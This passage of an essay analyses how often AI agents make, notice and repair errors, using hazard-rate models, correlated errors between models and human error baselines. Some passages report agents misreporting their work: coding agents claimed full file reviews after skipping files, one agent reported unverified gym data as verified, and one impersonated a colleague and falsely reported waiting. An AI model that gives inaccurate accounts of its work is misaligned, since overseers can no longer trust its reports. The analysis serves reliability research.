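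After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. Without any visible sign of trouble, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Language models judged whether agents had noticed by reading their written reasoning, so an agent that recognised a mistake without writing about it would not count.

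Noticing an error and repairing it were quite separate. In software work, agents' reasoning overlooked the mistake 76% of the time, but they solved the task in 72% of the runs because a failing test exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. Agents operating a computer usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. They had no comparable test to show whether a repair had worked.

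Errors also came in clusters.

| Work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Operating a computer | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If whether a step was wrong depended only on the previous step, a string of wrong steps would last an average of 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in computer work. Agents therefore return to sensible-looking steps quite quickly, but that does not repair the damage. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 12, the file will still be gone even if every later step is reasonable. In 84% of the failed runs in these two kinds of work, the final step looked correct.

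Some of this clustering must come from differences between tasks. A hard task produces many wrong steps, and so many consecutive ones, even if one error doesn't cause the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing tool calls within the same run. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. Lee examined cases where the same model succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others.

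For each task, Lee defined the expected tools as those used in more than half of the successful runs. After an agent called a tool outside this set, the chance that its next call would be too rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1% to about 41%. The rise was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 points in successful runs.

But an unexpected call may not be an error. An agent that searches the web for a fact instead of querying a database may need three searches in a row, and all three would count as departures even if it found the right answer. The similar rises in failed and successful runs suggest that much of the clustering is harmless. Self-conditioning could explain some of the rest.

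Lee also found that successful and failed runs used the expected tools about equally often during the first half of a run, and diverged clearly only towards the end. Lee argues from this that agents drift gradually into failure, and that no single early mistake decides the outcome. But an agent can form a wrong belief at the start and keep calling the usual tools for some time, so tool names alone can't rule out an early mistake. Wang and colleagues traced the errors behind 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and found that half had occurred within the first 18% of the run.

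### Evidence that agents ignore

In 68 of those 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Checking the recipient's name at any of those turns would have revealed the problem.

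Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and no response in the 95 runs fully removed an error's effects. Runs in which an agent fully repaired its error would usually have succeeded and been excluded, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often repairs fail. When repairs failed, the agent typically made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one. A language model did all the annotation and no human checked its judgements, although it placed the start of the error within one step of earlier human labels in 59% of the runs that had them.

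Agents, like proofreaders, seem more likely to miss an error that looks valid. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraishan that introduced faults into agents' tools. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%. Proofreaders find up to 95% of non-words but about 70% of wrong words. The tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly.

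Agents can also skip steps and report having done them. In a study by Smyth and colleagues, also cited by Wang and colleagues, coding agents skipped some of the files they were assigned to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose the gap. Anyone who relied on the agents' reports to count completed steps would badly underestimate their omissions. Working through a list of files is close to a rote procedure, although judging each file's contents is not.

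### When a repair goes wrong

A repair can introduce an error of its own. Suppose an agent sends a payment, and the confirmation gets lost. If the agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again, the customer pays twice. In UndoBench, another test that Wang and colleagues describe, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. A person who can't remember whether they have posted an entry also risks omitting or repeating it, but can check the ledger before deciding.

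Starting again is a cruder repair. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that used the fewest expected tools, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee predicted this statistically, without restarting any runs, and assumed that restarted runs would use the expected tools as often as successful ones do. Returning an agent to an earlier point is less promising when the plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the problem was the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

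A separate checker has to find an error before it can be repaired. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to locate the first mistake in each run. The best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer runs. This test is stricter than the one for human code inspectors, who get credit for any error they find. The models did better when they only had to say whether a run had failed.

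A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained to locate mistakes did so more accurately than these much larger ones. When it chose among several attempts at the same task, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing a good attempt avoids the need for repair, but running several attempts takes several times as much work, and the choice can't undo a payment already made in one of the others.

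### Failures that stay hidden for weeks

Errors can last much longer when an agent runs continuously. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. Each failure went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but a person reading its output discovered about 70% of the failures.

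In one case, a formatting fault caused a request to fail, and the software saved the error messages in place of research notes. A language model summarised them as a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face and sent the user an analysis of it. A conventional program would probably have stopped or produced obvious nonsense, either of which is easier to notice than an error in a well-written report.

People also caused some of the silent failures. One daily job never ran because its last setup step, adding a line to the schedule, depended on someone remembering to do it. The job had already been written, tested and registered, so the omission closely resembles the post-completion errors in the laboratory. Three faults in the checking software then hid it. In the 60-day failure, the computer's security settings blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal.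 A checker that counts failed checks as "no errors" will report perfect accuracy when it cannot inspect the work, however bad the work is.

Wu selected only failures that had stayed hidden, so automated tests were bound to look poor at finding them. All 22 failures came from a single system that Wu designed and runs. They show that a deployed agent's errors can last for weeks, but we can't use them to estimate what share of errors last that long.

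### A constant chance of failure

How often workers finish tasks of different lengths shows the overall effect of errors and repairs. The research organisation METR measured this by giving people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software, and defining a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate stays the same from one minute of a task to the next. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving a task of length *t* is

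*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*).

This is the baseline formula with time in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and it determines every other horizon. The length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

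Human results fit a constant hazard less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took around 12 hours. A constant hazard would have reduced the success rate to 25% at 3 hours and 0.4% at 12. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the figure for 6 hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but also warned that the pattern could come from combining results from people with different abilities.

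### A falling hazard

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reason was an analysis that Gus Hamilton had carried out the month before, using a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change with time. The chance of survival is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(λ*t*)^*k*),

and the hazard rate at time *t* is *k*λ(λ*t*)^(*k* − 1). If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so a worker who has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than one who has just started.

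Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord describes the models' values as clustering around 0.6. Each time the length of a task doubles, the hazard falls by 35% at *k* = 0.37, by 24% at 0.6 and by 7% at 0.9. As models improved, λ fell steadily but *k* hardly changed.

A lower *k* is not better or worse in itself. The table compares workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

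| *k* | Success on a 6-minute task | Success on a 10-hour task | Longest task completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.1% | 52 seconds |
| 0.9 | 92% | 0.4% | 33 seconds |
| 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 | 74% | 20% | 0.04 seconds |

The worker with the human value of *k* does best on the longest tasks and worst on short ones. The last entry can't be right, because clerks take far longer than 0.04 seconds to copy a field and still get more than 99% of fields right. The human curve may describe software tasks lasting minutes or hours, but we can't extend it to the single actions that make up a rote procedure.

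The models' curves are also uncertain at high reliability. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which Ord says fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves nearly agree near the 50% horizon, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but accepts that the data aren't enough to choose between them.

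Claude Opus 4.5 had a very good 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low, more human value of *k*. Instead, its estimated *k* was similar to those of other models, while its λ was close to the human value. Ord was puzzled and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

### Whether people repair errors better

In the three-state model, better repair lowers the chance of failing at the next step (the hazard), but doesn't make it fall as the task goes on. This is a problem for the explanation that people have a lower *k* than agents because they fix their errors and agents don't. With *q* = 3%, *b* = 5% and no repair, the hazard starts at zero, because an error has to occur before it can do damage, and gradually rises towards 3%. With a 25% chance of repair, it also starts at zero but levels off at about 0.5%.

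If error repair improved during a task, the hazard rate could fall as the task went on. A programmer who has spent three hours with an unfamiliar program may recognise a wrong result that they would have missed in the first ten minutes. METR's success rates can't confirm this plausible explanation because they are based only on whether each attempt succeeded.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling hazard without any repair, as with the arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 2 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour. The average hazard at the start is 1.05. After an hour, 14% of the attempts at hard tasks have survived, compared with 90% of the attempts at easy ones, so the survivors' average hazard is about 0.35. After two hours it is 0.14. A Weibull curve through the survival rates at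 one and two hours has a *k* of 0.41, close to the human value, even though no worker in the example repairs errors or improves.

Differences in ability between people would have the same effect, since the less able drop out early. The human curve combines many people, whereas each model has its own curve. Differences between tasks affect both kinds of curve, although people and models may not find the same tasks hard. Part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 could therefore come from pooling people.

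METR also does not observe when in a run an agent fails, so the hazard at three hours must be inferred by comparing success on short tasks with success on long ones. A hazard that falls with task length could mean that long tasks contain more routine work per hour, such as waiting for a program to run or making the same change to many files. In that case, the risk of failure could stay constant or even rise during each individual task.

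Direct evidence doesn't settle whether people or agents are better at noticing and repairing their errors. The people in Allwood and Montgomery's experiment caught 45% of their errors, while the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied caught about one in seven of their first mistakes without outside help. But about half of the errors people caught were in calculation, while the agents' first mistakes were most often in reasoning or planning. People may be poor at finding those errors too, since Panko gives a detection rate of almost zero for design errors in spreadsheets. A fair test would give people and agents the same procedure, introduce the same errors at known steps, and record who noticed them, how soon, and whether the repair worked.

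### Newer records

Ord's revision relied on a set of tasks that were already becoming too easy for models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The following month, Ajeya Cotra of METR discussed the newest estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of measuring it. The very long tasks matter most for estimating whether the hazard keeps falling.

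If the hazard is constant, as Ord originally assumed, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete tasks of up to about 10 minutes 99% of the time. With a *k* of 0.6, the limit would be under 40 seconds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

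## The error rate a model would need to match human work

In the pooled clinical counts, single entry leaves errors in about 0.29% of fields and double entry in 0.14%. To turn these rates into a target for a model, we have to decide how long the task is and how often the model should finish it without any errors.

### Targets for a flawless run

To complete *N* steps without an error with probability *s*, a worker needs an error rate per step of

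*e* = 1 − *s*^(1/*N*),

which is the baseline formula solved for *e*.

| Length of task | Flawless half the time | Flawless 90% of the time | Flawless 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.007% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

At the single-entry error rate of 0.29%, a clerk will copy 1,000 fields perfectly only about 5% of the time, compared with about 25% at the double-entry rate. To copy all 1,000 perfectly 99% of the time, the clerk could make only one error in about 100,000 fields, a rate nearly 300 times lower than the single-entry rate. A test that fails a model for one wrong step in 1,000 therefore sets a standard most offices could not meet.

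Some offices may do better than these percentages suggest, because errors that come in clusters, as at the two Malian sites, spoil fewer batches.

A check can make up for a high error rate. If a worker errs on 0.3% of steps and a check catches 90% of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls to 0.03%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncaught error rises from 5% to 74%. The check would have to catch about 96.5% of errors to raise that chance to 90%, and about 99.7% to raise it to 99%.

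### What "human level" refers to

People use "human level" to mean the work of one person, a person with a checker, or a whole organisation, and the error rates of these differ by a factor of about 40.

| Human target | Example | Comparable result for a model |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | Single entry, 0.29% of fields | One model doing the task once, with a chance to correct itself |
| A worker with a checker | Double entry, 0.14% of fields | Two attempts, with a rule or person to settle differences |
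| An organisation | Babbage's table after repeated proofreading, about 0.007% of entries | The whole system, including software checks and human review |

A lone worker's error rate is the right comparison for judging whether a failure shows that a model can't reason, since nobody doubts that a clerk who miscopies a field understands copying. An employer who replaces one clerk and keeps every later check can also start from that rate. If the employer also plans to drop the second clerk, the model has to match the error rate of double entry. A bank that lets a model send statements directly to customers should compare the model's error rate with the rate of errors that reach customers now, after all the bank's checks.

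Much of the disagreement about whether models have reached human level could come from some people comparing a model with a single clerk and others comparing it with the clerk's whole office. Both can be right, because an office can correctly complete a procedure that a clerk working alone would get wrong.

### Why equal error rates can carry unequal risk

An error rate counts a wrong digit in the pence column the same as a wrong digit in the thousands column. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure severity separately from frequency. They weight each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, then multiply the average weight by the chance of a violation to get the risk. An agent that breaks a rule weighted 0.25 on 4% of tasks therefore has the same risk, 0.01, as one that breaks a rule weighted 1 on 1% of tasks. They leave this measure out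 of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures. In simulated airline customer service, the most common violation among the 15 models they tested was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Volume matters too. A clerk who copies 2,000 fields a day at the single-entry rate makes about six errors. A model with a tenth of that error rate makes about 58 errors a day if it processes 200,000 fields. The model's records are more accurate on average, but whoever corrects them has ten times as many errors to find in a hundred times as much material. Speed also leaves less time to fix an error before it does harm.

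Some errors are also easier to spot than others. Suppose a clerk gets 0.3% of fields wrong and a checker, who knows the errors clerks make, catches 90% of them. In 100,000 fields, 30 errors get through. If a model gets only 0.1% wrong but its errors look plausible and the checker catches half, 50 get through. The final records are worse even though the model made a third as many errors as the clerk.

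Errors can also happen together. If 100 clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading an ambiguous instruction, about one will probably misread it. If 100 copies of one model have the same 1% chance but all read the instruction the same way, there is a 99% chance that none will misread it and a 1% chance that all will. The average number of errors is the same, but an office that can easily correct one clerk's work may be unable to redo everything at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, 2025) calls this monoculture collapse. It also warns of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating the work independently.

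### How often models share errors

If a second copy of a model repeats the first copy's errors, its accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a checker. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measured this on a simple action in *From Seeing to Reporting*. They gave models a screenshot and an instruction and asked for the point to click. They then checked how many wrong clicks a second click would expose by landing somewhere else.

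| Model making the first click | Errors exposed by the same model | Errors exposed by a different model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% | 52% |

With a single click, GPT-6.1 hit 88.5% of 200 targets. If its errors were independent, a second click would expose an error in the first at least 88% of the time, because it would usually land on the target, but it did so only 17% of the time. Using a different model for the second click exposed far more errors, but it also flagged more clicks in total, so someone would have more disagreements to settle.

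The next table applies GPT-6.1's figures to a model that gets 0.3% of fields wrong. It assumes that someone correctly settles every disagreement. Fields are not clicks, so the results are only an illustration.

| Checker | Errors caught | Residual rate | Chance of 1,000 correct fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Second copy, errors shared as in the click test | 17% | 0.25% | 8% |
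| Different model, errors shared as in the click test | 61% | 0.12% | 31% |
| Second copy, errors independent | 99.7% | 0.0009% | 99% |

Different models share errors on many other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

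Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so even models that err independently would share more errors than random choice predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' responses to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Among 38 models, the average score was 0.167 for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar. Choosing a dissimilar model as a checker may therefore help, but even dissimilar models shared more errors than chance would produce.

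Adding more models brings limited benefit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The average correlation between Kohli's nine judges was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. Adding more judges with a correlation of 0.39 would never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. However, Kohli counted any departure from the majority of 100 people as an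 error, and people disagree on many of the items.

Forecasting errors are also more correlated among models than among people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Letting a model reason before it answers reduces errors but can make the remaining ones harder to detect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without thinking and 51% with it. The match rate rose with thinking in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Thinking also reduced the share of problems that the models usually got wrong to little more than a third. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines the extreme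 case, a *self-consistent error*, as one in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 additional attempts, so repeating the question cannot expose it.

Adding more checks helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives an example in which half of the answers are wrong at first and each check catches 70% of errors on average. If the checks are independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five of them will be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, only 95.3% will be. The first check removes the errors that are easy to detect, so most of the errors left for later checks are ones that this kind of checker tends to miss. If every check misses the same 10% of errors, a model with a raw error rate of 0.3% can never get below 0.03%, however many checks are added.

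Most of these tasks require more judgement than copying a field does. Errors on rote steps may be less correlated, particularly if they come from chance slips rather than a consistent misreading.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can remove chance slips. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To finish it half the time without any checking, a worker could make only about one error in 1.5 million moves on average.

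In each call, the model received the method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The software repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since earlier experiments suggested that such replies often contained confused reasoning. The system made all the moves correctly.

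Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the winning answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If the model errs once in 1,000 answers, a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a billion moves and gives the model about a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle. With a single answer per move, it would have almost no chance. A lead of three requires at least three calls for every move, or more than three million in all.

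Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. On a move the model gets wrong 60% of the time, like the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping, the same voting rule would choose the wrong answer 77% of the time.

To test whether errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence because, at one error per 1,000 moves, the first run would contain only about ten errors, and seeing none of ten repeated is compatible with a repeat rate of up to 26%. The full puzzle provided clearer evidence that errors were related. When the researchers counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independence would predict. Discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors, but one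 move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Voting can also make an inconsistent worker more reliable than a consistent one. Rabanser and colleagues give a perfect consistency score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, and a score of 0.04 to one that has a 60% chance of success on every task. They reason that people can find and work around the first agent's failures. Voting would not fix those failures, but it could raise the second agent's success rate to about 98% if its answers are easy to compare and the winning answer must lead by ten votes.

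### How much testing a low error rate requires

A short run without errors proves very little. By the baseline formula, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. We can rule out an error rate with 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *e*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*),

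which is close to 3/*e* when *e* is small. For a rate of 0.03%, *n* is 9,985, or roughly 10,000 steps.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.29% (single entry) | 1,030 |
| 0.14% (double entry) | 2,140 |
| 0.03% (a 0.3% worker with a check that catches 90%) | 10,000 |
| 0.001% (1,000 flawless steps, 99% of the time) | 300,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion |

Even one error means the test needs more steps. Showing that a model's error rate is below 0.03% takes about 15,800 steps if it makes one error and about 21,000 if it makes two.

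The model's true error rate also has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A model with a rate of 0.01%, a third of the limit, would get through 10,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a rate of about 0.001%.

Ten runs of 1,000 steps may not provide 10,000 independent steps. Applying Kohli's formula for judges to the steps of a run gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the correlation between steps is only 0.01, 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and ten error-free runs would rule out only error rates above about 0.33%. If a single condition decides a whole run, such as how the model reads the instructions at the start, ten error-free runs count as only ten trials, and up to 26% of future runs could still fail.

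The steps in the test also have to resemble the real work. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, and found that some models were much more sensitive to the wording than others. A model with a low error rate on the test may therefore make more errors if the real instructions are worded differently.

A model can complete 10,000 steps quickly, whereas a clerk copying 2,000 fields a day would need a week. Getting correct answers to check the model against is harder. A program can calculate every correct total or move, but only a person can determine what someone wrote by hand on a form. If double entry supplies the reference answers and leaves 0.14% of them wrong, it is not accurate enough on its own to show that a model's error rate is below 0.03%.

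The million-step run is long enough to show that the system meets a strict target. If errors were independent, the run rules out a residual error rate above about 0.0003% per move. This result applies to the complete system on this puzzle, not to a single answer from gpt-4.1-mini.

### Which standard should apply

The argument for parity with people is that they do the work now. If an office already accepts an error in 0.29% of its fields, rejecting a model that makes fewer and equally harmful errors would leave the office with worse records. Parity also adjusts the standard to the difficulty of the work. People get 6.57% of values wrong when they abstract medical records, so a model with a 3% error rate would improve on them at that task, though it would be much worse than a person copying forms. But error rates can differ widely between offices doing the same work, as they did between the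 West African sites, so an employer has to measure its own office's rate instead of relying on a general human rate.

Others argue that a model should match ordinary software, since a computer can carry out a rote procedure written as code with almost no slips. A mistake in the code may affect every record, but one correction fixes the procedure for all future records.

Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Machines*, tested this alternative on a procedure for giving a device an address on a mobile network. In the case they tested, the correct steps were to authorise the device, look up its fixed address and record the assignment. In three arrangements, a model received the written procedure in different ways and called a separate tool for each step. In the fourth, it called one tool, a conventional program that carried out all the steps. Four Qwen models each tried every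 arrangement 50 times. The single tool gave the most correct runs, the fewest errors and the shortest delays. Most of the remaining errors came from the smallest model, which sometimes called the tool more than once, although the task required exactly one call.

In a second test, three of the models had to call up to 50 tools in order. The best was almost perfect up to 30 steps but much less reliable at 50, and the other two got sharply worse by 20. In most failures, the model stopped early. With 30 runs at each length, even a perfect result would have been compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5% per run.

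Garigipati and colleagues also explain why a network operator might not want to rely on scripts. Someone has to write, test and deploy each one, the number of special cases grows, and a script can fail when the network is in a state that its programmer didn't expect. A model can follow a new procedure from a description in ordinary language. This is a good reason to use a model for procedures that change often or have irregular inputs, but a much weaker one for a fixed list of steps that someone will run thousands of times.

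Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program could solve their puzzle, but they chose it to study how models behave over very long tasks.

The remaining standard sets the tolerance by the consequences of an error. If an office processes *V* fields a year, an uncaught error costs *L* on average, and the office can accept a yearly loss of *B*, the highest acceptable residual rate is

*B* / (*V* × *L*).

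With a million fields and an acceptable total loss of $10,000, the highest acceptable error rate is 0.1% if each error costs $10 and 0.0001% if each costs $10,000. Safety regulators set limits in a similar way. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which does not depend on how often a person would make the same error.

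They also argue that the requirement should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful if a person approves its work, but not if its output takes effect immediately. This safeguard depends on the person noticing errors, and someone inspecting a spreadsheet or program alone finds about half of them.

Basing the limit on consequences is the best way to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, because an error rate, whether a clerk's or a program's, doesn't measure how much harm an error does. But someone has to estimate that harm, and the resulting limit may be too low to verify by testing. People may not meet it either. If the tolerance for a medical database is 0.1%, human abstractors at 6.57% and a model at 3% both fail, and rejecting the model would leave the database with more than twice as many errors as the model would make.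 The hospital could instead use the model and spend the time it saves on checking, as long as the checkers can recognise the model's errors.
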